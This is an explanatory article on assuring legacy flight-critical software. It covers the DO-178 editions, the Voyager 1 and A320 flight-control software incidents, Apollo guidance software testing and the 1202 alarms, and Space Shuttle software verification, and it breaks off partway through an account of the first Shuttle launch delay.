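# Assurance of legacy flight-critical software

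## What legacy flight software is and what trust in it rests on

Legacy flight software is software that an aviation authority or a space programme accepted for flight under an earlier standard or process, and that people still fly, reuse or study. Assuring it means gathering evidence that it is fit for its job and judging how much that evidence establishes. Assurance matters most for flight-critical software, whose failure could cause the loss of the vehicle or its occupants. Examples are the code that moves an airliner's elevators and the code that guided Apollo's lunar module to its landings.

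Regulators use the word "legacy" more narrowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178, now in its fourth edition, as a standard for software on civil aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) defines legacy software as software that the agency approved under one of the first three editions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same definition in its parallel guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). This definition excludes Apollo and Space Shuttle software, though anyone assessing that software faces the same problems.

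### Old software still in flight

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, still runs code from that decade. In November 2023 a memory chip failed in its flight data subsystem, the computer that packages measurements for transmission, making about 3% of that computer's memory unusable. Engineers moved the affected code to working parts of the memory and transmitted the new version across 24 billion kilometres. They had readable data again on 20 April 2024, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). The spacecraft kept flying throughout, so this software is not flight-critical in the strict sense, but the mission depends on it to return usable data.

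Voyager 1's data have stopped again. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the mission team noticed the problem on 14 November 2026. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) describes a strong carrier signal with nothing encoded in it. NASA was still diagnosing the problem on 27 November, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026). Mars Odyssey and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter fall between Voyager and recent spacecraft in age. Both are more than 20 years old and still operating (Foust, 2026).

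The Airbus A320 family has carried airline passengers since 1988. Its elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, turns commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without any command. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". On 28 November EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify ELACs running software standard L104. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US-registered aircraft, and the agency expected about 550 of them to need work.

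The software fix for newer aircraft essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). ch-aviation understood that older aircraft needed new hardware instead. The rule now in force, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), bars L104 from the affected aircraft and accepts either a standard called L103+ or any later eligible unit. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* described an investigation without firm conclusions, and EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". But airlines had to fly the older standard for several months, which is a reason not to assume that newer flight software is safer.

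### Why software that does not wear out can become unsafe

A fault is a defect in the software or its requirements. A failure is wrong behaviour in operation, which occurs when conditions trigger a fault. It may occur decades after the fault was introduced, or never. A latent fault is a fault in released software that nobody has yet found.

Unlike metal or insulation, a program does not degrade with use. Given the same inputs, the same internal state and a working processor, it will behave the same way after forty years. But its hardware and inputs can change. On Voyager 1, some of the memory that held the code went bad, though the code itself was still sound. In the A320, radiation may have altered data the flight controls depended on.

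A change of use can do as much damage, and the standard example is the first Ariane 5, lost after launch from Kourou on 4 June 1996. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, attributes the loss to an unhandled exception that occurred when the software converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. Engineers had carried that line of code over unchanged from Ariane 4. On the older rocket's gentler path, the number always fitted into 16 bits, so the fault stayed latent through repeated flights. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and the number overflowed within the first minute.

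So "is this software safe?" has no answer until someone adds the version, the hardware, the inputs and the job.

### Three kinds of evidence

Trust in flight software rests on how it was developed, how it performed in reviews and tests, and how it has behaved in service.

Evidence about how software was made consists largely of documents. Leslie Johnson, in a practitioner's account of DO-178B, describes a documentation trail proving that the developers carried out their processes and corrected them along the way, with evidence of critique for each document, review, analysis and test. Such records can show that the developers were disciplined, in that somebody reviewed each requirement, a test exists for it, and somebody decided what to do about each known problem. They cannot show that the result is right, because a team can follow a good procedure and still agree on a wrong requirement.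 Old software poses a further difficulty, because this evidence is unavailable if the records were lost or never existed, and nobody can go back and hold a design review that did not take place in 1970.

Product evidence is easier to obtain for old software, because engineers can analyse or test the code today if they have it and something to run it on. It is also more direct, since a passed test shows that this version produced the right output for this input. But the test is weak evidence about inputs that nobody tried, and even high structural coverage, a measure of which parts of the code the tests exercised, cannot reveal a missing requirement.

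That last gap is the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks that software meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements describe what the vehicle needs. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320, landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with an unexpected tailwind. Its software held back the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until sensors indicated that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. The software had met its requirements, so more testing against them would not have revealed the problem.

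Service can expose both sorts of mistake because real flights can involve conditions that the test plan left out. Product service history is the recorded operation of known software in a known environment, offered as evidence for approval. It covers only the conditions that arose and the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. For statistical reasons, even a long record is weaker evidence about the rarest and worst failures than it seems.

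The safety record of certified software also depends on what counts as a fault. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This may well be fair for coding errors, but the claim is much weaker if it also covers requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its requirements specified. An assessor of old software has to count defective requirements as faults, and so cannot treat the DO-178 record as spotless.

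### DO-178 from 1982 to 2011

DO-178 mainly covers the first two kinds of evidence, and what an assessor can expect to find in the file for an old approval depends heavily on which edition was used. RTCA, a US non-profit that advises the FAA, writes the standard jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12.

American and European committees began work in 1980, and RTCA published the first edition, DO-178, in January 1982. According to Elliott, it sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, and applicants were expected to meet its intent without specific objectives or guidance on how to reach them. It did not discuss the software process, and companies could not tell which documents the authorities wanted to see. The 1985 revision, DO-178A, added rigorous requirements for process and documentation and graded software as Level 1, 2 or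 3. Elliott reports that whole projects failed because applicants and authorities understood the revision differently, and that practice varied from region to region.

*Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, calls DO-178B (1992) a total rewrite. DO-178B introduced the present software levels and put much more weight on tests derived from requirements. In 2004 the FAA and EASA asked for a revision, partly to absorb lessons from DO-178B and partly because new techniques had arrived. The revised standard, DO-178C, is dated 13 December 2011 and kept the same levels. The committee covered the new techniques in supplements, one each for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). A separate document covers tool qualification, the evidence needed before anyone may rely on a tool's output without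 checking it.

The worst effect a failure could have determines the software level, which determines how much evidence the standard requires. The examples for Levels B to D below are Elliott's.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Uncommanded elevator movement breaks the structure |
| B | Hazardous: the crew can barely cope, or some occupants suffer serious or fatal injuries | Lufthansa flight 2904 |
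| C | Major: a significant but smaller loss of safety | Fire-suppression gas enters the cabin when there is no fire |
| D | Minor: noticeable | A navigation database drops out and the crew changes route |
| E | No effect on safety or crew workload | Passenger entertainment stops |

The level comes from the safety analysis of the whole system, so identical code may need Level C in one aircraft and Level A in another. The FAA accepts Level 2 software under the older DO-178A where the new installation requires Level B, C or D, but not where it requires Level A. The level can also affect what someone inherits with the system, because under DO-178C the approved type design data at Level D does not include source code or the design description.

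### One in a billion

The best-known number in this field is a ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. It began as a reading of accident records. In its 1988 guidance on system safety the FAA explained that the numerical criteria came from historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents in which failures had played a part. Roughly one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of those. That gives one accident per ten million hours from all systems together, and the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the remaining step. Assume that a large aircraft has 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and share the allowance equally:

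10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition.

The hundred is an assumed round number. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the overall allowance. The regulators also did not intend the figure to be used on its own. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 text, still presents its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement.

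The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as a runaway elevator. Analysts can work towards it by combining the measured failure rates of valves, wires and chips. Design errors have no such measured rates, and Rapita Systems explains that there is no agreed way to calculate them, so the industry asks for a disciplined process of finding and removing errors. Level A approval means that the applicant satisfied every objective that DO-178 sets for Level A. Nobody has measured the software's failure rate at 10⁻⁹, so an assessor who finds that figure beside an old program should ask where it came from.

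### Spacecraft and military aircraft

All of this applies to civil aviation. The FAA wrote its software guidance for type-certificated aircraft, engines and propellers, and for equipment it authorises separately under technical standard orders. NASA accepts its spacecraft software under its own engineering requirements. Military services generally decide for themselves whether their aircraft are airworthy, though they may require DO-178 by contract.

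The best-documented old systems predate DO-178. Apollo flew in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981, nine months before the standard's first edition appeared, so it makes no sense to ask whether their software complied. An item-by-item comparison could show which of the later objectives their surviving records would satisfy.

### Four decisions

The evidence an assessor needs depends on what somebody wants to do with the software.

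Legacy flight software needs the least assurance work when it stays unchanged in the same vehicle and the same role. The original acceptance stands unless something undermines it, so the work consists of watching for events that could, such as a new anomaly report (the formal record of a suspected fault and the decision about it), a substituted processor, or a different way of operating the vehicle.

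Reusing legacy software in a new setting requires more evidence than keeping it where it is, even if the code is unchanged. The first Ariane 5 was lost because of software reused from Ariane 4. Much of the old evidence describes how the software behaved in its original surroundings, and every difference in the new ones weakens that evidence. The FAA allows the original approval to carry over to a new installation, provided that the service record and software level are acceptable there.

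Reanalysing the software adds no risk in flight because it does not change the vehicle, but the results are hard to interpret. If a modern tool reports a defect in old code, someone still has to establish whether any real flight could trigger it. A clean result means only that one method, which cannot detect every kind of defect, found none.

Modification is the most demanding, because a repair can introduce a new fault. According to FlightGlobal, the A320 update that airlines had to remove was designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. Sometimes engineers have no choice, as with Voyager 1 in 2024, when they would have had no data if they had left the code in place. Even moving code without changing its logic requires engineers to find every reference to the old location. This is part of what civil regulators call change impact analysis, the study of what a modification can affect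 and what engineers must therefore verify again.

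## How the Apollo guidance software was tested

The people who built Apollo's guidance software left a detailed account of how they checked it. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in January 1970, wrote the programs and ran most of the tests. NASA approved the specifications, arranged tests of its own and decided whether each program could fly.

### A program frozen months before launch

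A lunar-landing mission carried two nearly identical Apollo Guidance Computers, one in the command module and one in the lunar module. *A Comprehensive Digital Simulation for the Verification of Apollo Flight Software* (Glick and Femino, 1970) lists 36,864 words of read-only fixed memory for each computer and 2,048 words of erasable memory for data that changed. At 16 bits a word, that is about 78 kilobytes per computer. A memory cycle took just under 12 microseconds, and an addition took two cycles.

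Programmers wrote in assembly language and used an interpreted language for vector and matrix arithmetic. They had so little erasable memory that unrelated routines had to share it. Some memory words had as many as seven uses, according to Bairnsfather's *Man-Rated Flight Software for the F-8 DFBW Program*, which describes an experimental aircraft that later reused the computer. A routine could work correctly on its own but go wrong in flight because another had overwritten its data.

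Timing caused similar trouble because two runs of the same program could execute its parts in different orders. A program called the Executive ran jobs in order of priority, another called Waitlist started short tasks at set times, and outside signals could interrupt both.

The software also had to recover from restarts, which the hardware forced when it detected certain problems. After a restart, the software rebuilt its queues of work and resumed from the last restart point. This was safe only if repeating the code after that point gave the same answer. Suppose a routine adds B to A and stores the result in A. If a restart makes the computer repeat the step, it adds B twice. Apollo programmers avoided this by storing the sum in a spare word C, setting a new restart point, and only then copying C into A. If a programmer forgot to do this, the error had no effect until a restart happened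 between two particular instructions.

Workers made the fixed memory by threading wires through or around magnetic cores, and the path of each wire stored the ones and zeros. Engineers called the finished memory, and the program in it, a rope. Nobody could alter a rope after manufacture, so the program had to be ready three to four months before launch, leaving time to weave it and test it in the assembled spacecraft. Yet according to *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971), astronauts, NASA and MIT itself kept suggesting improvements until launch, and each one needed testing.

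### Four simulators

Programmers had to test the guidance software before much of the spacecraft hardware existed, and under conditions such as weightlessness that a laboratory cannot readily provide. MIT therefore simulated both the computer and the spacecraft in software. Its all-digital simulator, which ran on an IBM 360/75 mainframe, took the flight program from the same library that supplied the punched tape for making the computer's rope memory. It executed the program one instruction at a time, reproducing the guidance computer's rounding, overflow and timing. A second part of the simulator calculated how the spacecraft would respond, accounting for propellant sloshing, gyroscope drift and the hills under the landing radar.

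Testers also used the second part to judge whether the flight program's results were correct. It held a "true" altitude, for example, which they could compare with the altitude the program had estimated from imperfect sensors. They could stop the simulation at any instruction, inspect the memory, force a restart, or save the entire state to resume later. By default the simulator varied some conditions at random so that runs would exercise different branches and timings, but testers could also repeat a run bit for bit.

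In most applications, the simulator needed about 0.8 seconds to simulate one second of flight. Building and maintaining it took an estimated 50 person-years over five years, nearly as much as the average of 60 person-years needed to produce and verify one flight program.

These tests could check the software only against effects that somebody had thought to model. In March 1969 the crew of Apollo 9 fired the lunar module's descent engine for a long burn with the two spacecraft docked. Glick and Femino ran the simulator from the same starting conditions and compared the results with telemetry. Most variables agreed closely, but the rotation about the thrust axis did not. The real spacecraft kept drifting to one edge of the range that its autopilot allowed, and its thrusters kept pushing it back, as if something were twisting it steadily.

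The engine's manufacturer had no data on such a torque because its test rigs did not measure it. The investigators suspected that exhaust gas was swirling in the nozzle. They added a torque proportional to thrust to the simulation, and the simulated curve then roughly matched the real one in shape, size and period. The match shows that the Apollo 9 software had been tested in a simulation that lacked a real torque on the spacecraft, which could have mattered in a landing, where pointing has to be accurate. It does not prove that swirling gas was the cause, since any steady torque of the right size would have much the same effect.

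The hybrid simulators were closer to the real equipment. MIT had one for each spacecraft, combining a real guidance computer with a mock-up of the cockpit, while analogue and digital machines simulated the vehicle's motion. Rewritable memory replaced the rope memory, so engineers could load a new version of the software quickly. A person could work the keyboard and hand controllers in real time, which the all-digital simulator did not originally allow. But the analogue machines' output varied slightly, so nobody could repeat a run exactly.

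MIT's Systems Test Laboratory had complete sets of guidance hardware, with real radars, optics and inertial units, but no simulation of the spacecraft's motion. Operators found faults that had not appeared in the simulators, because real hardware has quirks that nobody had modelled. The simplest tool was the engineering simulator, which ran the guidance equations in a high-level language without the flight code. It was fast enough to run many trials under varied conditions.

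### From one equation to a whole mission

MIT divided its testing into six levels. For each test, engineers wrote a plan giving the objective, the starting conditions, the sequence of programs and the criteria for judging the result. They then ran the test, compared the output with other simulations, and often repeated it several times before they were satisfied.

Level 1 tested the mathematics before any flight code existed. Design engineers programmed the equations in the high-level language, ran trial cases on the engineering simulator and judged the results themselves. They looked for faults in the method, such as a calculation that lost too much accuracy or a variable that went outside its permitted range.

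At Level 2 a programmer ran one finished block of flight code on the all-digital simulator, with only the parts of the environment that directly affected it. Comparing the output with Level 1's exposed mistakes in translating the equations into code. MIT later merged the two levels into "unit testing", in which the simulator ran both versions on the same data and printed the differences. This comparison could miss an error in the equations themselves, because both versions would contain it.

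Next, in Level 3, the programmers used the digital and hybrid simulators to check that the blocks in complete programs and routines fitted together logically. As they tested each path, they traced it on a master copy of the specification's logic charts and wrote down the test number and date. This resembles modern structural coverage, but it measured how much of the specified logic had been tested, not how much of the code. Johnson and Giller call that specification incomplete by definition, because it left out details such as timing, restarts and the layout of erasable memory. A chart with every path marked could therefore provide little evidence about memory conflicts and restarts, two of the most likely sources of trouble.

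Level 4 partly closed that gap. Designers and programmers together ran sequences of several programs, as a crew might use them, on both kinds of simulator. They looked for one program passing the wrong data to the next, two programs using the same erasable word at once, and conflicts over computing time. When they finished, MIT released the program for manufacture.

Level 5 repeated all the Level 3 and Level 4 tests on the released version to catch anything that late changes had broken. NASA was meant to review the results formally before accepting the program.

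Level 6 testing began after release and focused on one particular flight. Testers ran the planned timeline, trajectory and data on the all-digital simulator, adding typical and extreme equipment errors. Designers and programmers analysed the results and presented them to NASA as predictions of how the guidance system would perform. Testers also used the hybrid simulator to look for remaining faults, though by then the rope was in production.

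No level of testing covered everything. Johnson and Giller state that the integrated software was too long and complex to test in every conceivable sequence, so MIT concentrated on sequences that could reasonably occur in the mission. After the early flights succeeded, MIT exhaustively tested only what had changed.

### NASA's plan and what happened to it

In 1966 NASA made Bill Tindall responsible for all the guidance software that MIT was developing. The agency's validation plan of 4 October 1967, by Wilson, Kayton and colleagues, set out who should test what. In the plan, "qualification" meant that the contractor showed that the software met its specification, and "verification" meant that somebody independent of the contractor showed it again. Both would count as verification today.

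The independent testers would use the same three types of simulator and would deliberately cause every failure that the computer was supposed to monitor. The plan required an independent hybrid simulation before the rope could be manufactured. It also required each test facility to check its simulator against an approved master model of the spacecraft. This kept the facilities consistent, but anything missing from the master model could be missing from every simulator. The exhaust torque, for example, was evidently missing from MIT's model. After manufacture, NASA was to compare the contents of the rope bit for bit with the approved program.

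The plan included formal reviews. The First Article Configuration Inspection, held after Level 4, would authorise a "B" release for training. The Customer Acceptance Readiness Review would examine the Level 5 results and authorise an "A" release for flight. A flight readiness review would follow about a month before launch.

Johnson and Giller report that NASA never accepted a rope in this way. Every mission from Apollo 8 onwards, up to the time they wrote, flew the B release. Manufacture often began before the first review, so the factory was weaving flight memory on the basis of Level 4 testing. NASA and MIT replaced the first two reviews with regular working meetings and telephone calls, which they found more efficient, and kept only the flight readiness review. Because the 1967 plan records only what NASA intended, an assessor also needs dated test results to establish what was done.

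### Reading the code and flying with known faults

People also checked the programs by reading them. A documentation group separate from the programmers drew detailed flowcharts from the finished code, which gave MIT an independent check on the code's logic. This process was less formal than the inspections later used on the Shuttle.

Each program had one "rope mother", who approved its final version before manufacture. Jim Kernan was rope mother for the lunar module's program at least until Apollo 11, and Margaret Hamilton for the command module's. Popular accounts often give Hamilton the lunar module role. Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of a surviving guidance computer, corrected this on the forum Hacker News in a reply to henrygarner's *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (2026).

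A change to the specification needed a Program Change Request, which a NASA board had to approve. An internal MIT board could approve other changes. After release, anyone at NASA, MIT or another contractor who saw the program depart from its specification could file an Anomaly report. The form had sections for the cause of the problem, how to recognise it, its effect on the mission, how to avoid and recover from it, and a suggested correction.

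By the time a late fault was found, the rope memory that held the program had usually been made, and making a new one was a last resort. NASA normally left the fault in place for that flight, wrote a Program Note and corrected the code in a later release. The notes described known faults and oddities, and how to work around them, for crews and flight controllers. MIT staff reviewed them with the crew before each mission. The notes for Apollo 14, for example, covered a fault in gyroscope control that programmers corrected before Apollo 15.

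Handling known faults through written instructions was reasonable because nobody could edit the rope memory, but it made the software's safety depend partly on notes kept outside the program. Anyone who reuses such a program without its notes inherits its known faults without the instructions that made them acceptable.

### The 1202 alarms

During Apollo 11's descent to the Moon on 20 July 1969, the lunar module's computer raised several alarms. The best known, code 1202, meant that the Executive had no room to start another job.

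The trouble began in the hardware. The crew needed the rendezvous radar for finding the command module again, not for landing, and its switch was in the wrong position for the descent. In that position, the electronics that turned the antenna's angles into pulses for the computer behaved as if the antenna were trembling. The usual estimate is about 6,400 false pulses a second for each of two angles. Each pulse took one memory cycle away from the program, so at that rate the loss would be:

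2 × 6,400 × 11.7 microseconds ≈ 0.15 seconds in every second.

This is about 15% of the computer's time, close to the figure of 13% commonly given for the descent itself.

The landing program had too little time to spare. The computer started a new pass through its guidance calculations every two seconds, and now it sometimes did so before the previous pass had finished. Unfinished passes piled up until they filled the space for jobs. The Executive then raised the alarm and restarted, which cleared the backlog and let guidance continue from its last restart point. Stewart points out that the landing guidance was itself the lowest-priority job, so it would have been lost if the computer had dropped low-priority work to save the landing, as is popularly believed.

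Researchers are still investigating why the electronics sent false pulses. The older explanation involves two 800 Hz electrical supplies, one feeding the radar's angle sensors and the other serving as the reference for reading them. The interface document required the supplies to run at the same frequency but did not require their cycles to line up, and the resulting phase difference supposedly caused the false pulses. In some accounts, the phase drifted during the flight. Stewart objects that supplies locked to the same frequency cannot drift apart, so the phase difference stays essentially fixed once both are on. The supplies also ran at different voltages, 28 and 15 volts. In his team's first tests on real Apollo hardware, the voltage difference appeared to contribute more than the phase difference, at least for Apollo 11.

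Those results are preliminary, but they affect what lesson to draw about interfaces. If phase was the main cause, one more line in the interface document might have prevented the alarms, and a test could have passed or failed depending on when someone switched the supplies on. A voltage mismatch would be present every time, and a rule about phase would not remove it.

On either account, the simulators were unlikely to reveal the problem. Glick and Femino explain that the all-digital simulator did not model the radars when they were not under the guidance computer's control. A simulation of the descent with the switch in the Apollo 11 position would therefore have produced no false pulses. The hybrid simulator had the real conversion electronics but a simulated radar. Only the Systems Test Laboratory had both the real electronics and a real radar. After the flight, engineers there reproduced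 the alarms by running the descent programs with the switch in the wrong position. MIT thus had equipment that could reveal the fault, but it had not tested that combination of program and switch setting.

Ten months before the Apollo 11 landing, a task force chaired by George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, finished reviewing how the agency developed and verified this software. The task force had met 14 times. NASA's *Final Report Apollo Guidance Software Task Force* (1968) concluded that no major improvements remained to be made, but it endorsed plans to use hybrid simulators and crew trainers more for testing hardware, software and crew together. That was sound advice, since the alarms arose from a combination of the three.

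### The same computer in an aircraft

In the early 1970s NASA replaced the mechanical controls of an F-8 fighter with electronic ones to test digital fly-by-wire, in which a computer moves the control surfaces. Engineers chose the Apollo computer because it had proved reliable, surplus units were available from cancelled missions, and the Draper Laboratory still had the staff and simulators to support it. The aircraft first flew this way on 25 May 1972.

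About 60% of the F-8's software initially came from the lunar module's program, including most of the code for scheduling, displays and aligning the inertial unit. The flight-control code was new. The F-8 could manoeuvre beyond the limits of some Apollo hardware, so the engineers accepted a reduced flight envelope and avoided the mistake made with Ariane 5.

The programmers also had to rethink restart protection. Flight control took up to 91% of the computer's time, and Apollo's method of copying through a spare word would probably have pushed that close to 100%. So they wrote two copies of the control code, each with its own data, and alternated between them. Each copy read the past values that the other had stored and wrote its results elsewhere, so repeating a step did no harm. This saved time but doubled the memory required.

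The team kept Apollo's six levels of testing and its change forms. New code went through every level, while small changes to existing code could get fewer tests. Bairnsfather warns that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Changing one word could require extensive testing if that word set how often the program sampled its sensors, while replacing 30 words of logic might affect only one place in the program. Testers also triggered artificial restarts at many different times and places in the program. Experienced Apollo programmers read the code before its release.

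NASA added a full-scale test rig, the "Iron Bird", built from a second F-8 airframe with the real computer, hydraulics and backup controls. It first exposed significant problems in integrating the hardware, much as the Systems Test Laboratory had found faults that Apollo's simulators could not detect.

The Apollo rope factory was due to close in July 1972, so the F-8 team needed a way to make later changes without weaving new ropes. It left 16 places in the flight-control program where an address in erasable memory determined what ran next. By changing an address, engineers could divert the computer to a short piece of new code loaded before flight. They could therefore correct the program after the ropes were woven, but two flights with identical ropes could run different software.

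The software effort for this first phase took about 85 person-months and 95 hours of mainframe time, far less than for a single Apollo program. In 42 flights totalling 58 hours, the digital control system had no software or hardware failures. That is encouraging, though 58 hours is little evidence about rare failures. The aircraft had three analogue backup channels, so the pilot did not depend on the digital software alone.

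### Records to look for

An assessor of software from this period should ask for more than the code and a summary of the tests. The Apollo and F-8 files suggest this list:

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Specification and approved changes | Whether the edition matches the release, and whether it covers timing, restarts and shared memory |
| Test plans and results | Whether engineers set the pass criteria beforehand, and which version they ran |
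| Simulator descriptions | Which effects engineers modelled or left out, and how the results compared with flight data |
| Interface documents | Voltages, timing and switch positions as well as data formats |
| Anomaly reports | The cause of each fault, and whether a correction reached a later release |
| Program Notes and crew checklists | Which workarounds the software still needs |
| Data loaded before each flight | Constants, and any extra code that changed what the program did |
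| Minutes of acceptance reviews | Whether the reviews took place, and what results they considered |
| Program listing | What connects it to the memory that flew |

It can be hard to establish exactly which code flew. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *Apollo Software and Related Items* provides source listings for two releases, Colossus 249 and Luminary 131. Enthusiasts have read other programs from surviving rope memory modules, or rebuilt them from change records and known checksums. For Apollo 11, according to Stewart, the only source for either spacecraft's program is a pair of printouts in the MIT Museum's collection, and he has never been able to read a rope module containing that software. The printouts may well match what flew, but nobody has yet been able to check them against the ropes.

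## How the Space Shuttle software was checked, and which faults escaped

The Space Shuttle depended on its software even more than Apollo had. Like the experimental F-8, it had digital fly-by-wire controls. Its computers also monitored fuel levels and life support, which ground staff had done in earlier programmes, according to NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988). A manager who had worked with the Shuttle's computers since 1986 said in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* (2012) that 120 milliseconds without control could destroy the vehicle in some conditions.

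NASA and its contractors kept unusually full records of the faults they found, including how the most dangerous ones got past the checks.

### Four computers and a backup

In 1974, IBM won the contract for the main flight program, the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS). Its programmers wrote the operating system in assembly language and most of the rest in HAL/S, a high-level language developed for the Shuttle. PASS grew to about 420,000 lines, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). The whole program didn't fit in the computers' memory, so the computers loaded different parts for ascent, orbit and entry.

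During ascent and entry, four computers ran identical copies of PASS on identical data and compared results every 3 to 4 milliseconds. Each sent its own commands to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces. If one computer sent a wrong command, the pressure from the other three overpowered it. IBM's engineers described the design in interviews for Spector and Gifford's *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984).

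Running four copies of the software protected well against a broken computer but not against a software fault, which all four would contain and probably trigger at the same moment. NASA therefore decided in 1976 to put a different program in a fifth computer. Rockwell wrote this Backup Flight System from a subset of IBM's requirements. It read the data that PASS collected and calculated its own commands, which had no effect until an astronaut pressed a button on the hand controller. The crew could not switch back. IBM's engineers estimated that switching would be pointless after about ten seconds, and that in the worst case, when air pressure on the climbing vehicle peaked, the crew would have 0.4 seconds to act.

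The backup was only partly independent of PASS. According to *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981), the two shared requirements specifications, a programming language, a compiler and a type of computer. A wrong requirement could therefore cause both programs to fail. Adding the backup also complicated PASS. PASS ran whichever task was most urgent, while the backup gave each task a fixed slot, so IBM had to make PASS's timing predictable enough for the backup to follow. Garman, a senior manager in NASA's software division, reported that people on the project still argued about whether the combination was more reliable than a mature PASS alone. Flight experience could not settle the argument, because no crew had engaged the backup by the time of the 1996 study.

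### From requirements to crew training

NASA wrote the requirements, and the most detailed ones filled about 20 volumes. A NASA control board had to approve each change to them. There were more than 2,000 changes between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, according to *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, a Communications of the ACM column by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. At IBM, a requirements group checked that the programmers understood what NASA wanted and that the design reflected it.

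Formal inspection came next, before IBM combined new modules into a build. Developers and verifiers read the design and the code together, with a moderator. They compared variable names, units and ranges across each interface, and checked that every module started with the right values and cleaned up when it finished. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that IBM found about 80% of errors before each build and 98% before release. These percentages count only errors that were eventually found, so they are highest when a release is new. The inspections became rigorous only gradually. Jack Clemons, who managed both development and verification at IBM, told Spector and Gifford that his teams had applied the stricter methods consistently for only the last several years. Much of the first flight's code was older than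 that.

Programmers unit-tested each module against its design. By the mid-1980s, they had to test both outcomes of every decision in the changed code, a demanding form of structural coverage.

IBM then passed the software to a verification group that had its own senior managers and was told to assume that nobody had tested anything. In 1983 the group had about 80 people, compared with about 100 developers. For the first flight, some 50 people spent two years testing guidance, navigation and control, and wrote about 1,000 test cases. For later flights, the group tested the changed code and the code around it. An analyst compared the old and new source code and had to match every difference to an approved document.

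At first these verifiers tested the software only against its requirements, but Clemons said they soon learned to read the code as well. They wrote their tests first, to preserve some independence, then inspected the code and added more tests. In the guidance, navigation and control departments, over half of the verifiers' discrepancy reports (the Shuttle program's term for anomaly reports) came from reading the code, which cost much less than running tests.

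Time in the main test facility was scarce. The facility connected real flight computers to mainframes that simulated the vehicle, and testers could freeze a run at any instruction, as they could with Apollo's all-digital simulator. But before the first flight, it could run only three single-computer tests at once, or one test with three computers. James Orr, a verifier there, had to test an alignment procedure that took 18 hours to simulate. He had three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks, as he recalls in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015).

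After IBM released the software, NASA's Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory ran it with the vehicle's other electronic hardware. Astronauts also trained with the flight software in the Shuttle Mission Simulator, where their instructors invented combinations of failures that Clemons said nobody at IBM would have thought of. Although the simulator was meant for training, it also proved good at finding faults.

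Outside review was the last check to be added. In 1988, after the loss of Challenger, NASA hired another company, Intermetrics, to examine the work of IBM and Rockwell. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) explains that Intermetrics analysed requirements and code and judged whether the developers' tests were adequate, but seldom ran tests itself. It had to sign off before each flight. Between 1988 and 1999 its reviewers opened 777 issue reports, of which 164 were in the three most serious grades. About half of those 164 led to proposed changes in the software, and 13 concerned problems that could have caused the loss of a mission or a vehicle. The review took roughly 3% of the annual software budget.

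### The fault that delayed the first launch

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to lift off, the backup failed to synchronise with PASS. The trouble was in PASS, although most people assumed that the backup was at fault. It had begun some 30 hours earlier, when the first of the computers was switched on.

At start-up, that computer needed the current time to schedule its regular tasks in step with the vehicle's telemetry. PASS computers did not normally read a clock, because four computers would get four slightly different times. Instead, they used the start time of the next task in the queue, which was always close to the present and identical in every machine. The first computer to start could use its clock because its queue was supposed to be empty.

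Then programmers changed a routine that prepared the data buses, and the new version left an entry in the queue. The computer now mistook a moment slightly in the future for the present. This did no harm until a second change lengthened a delay in the routine from 50 to 80 milliseconds. From then on there was a window of 15 milliseconds in each second when the computer would conclude that its chosen start time had already passed, and would postpone its tasks by one 40-millisecond cycle. The chance of hitting the window was:

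15 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 in 67.

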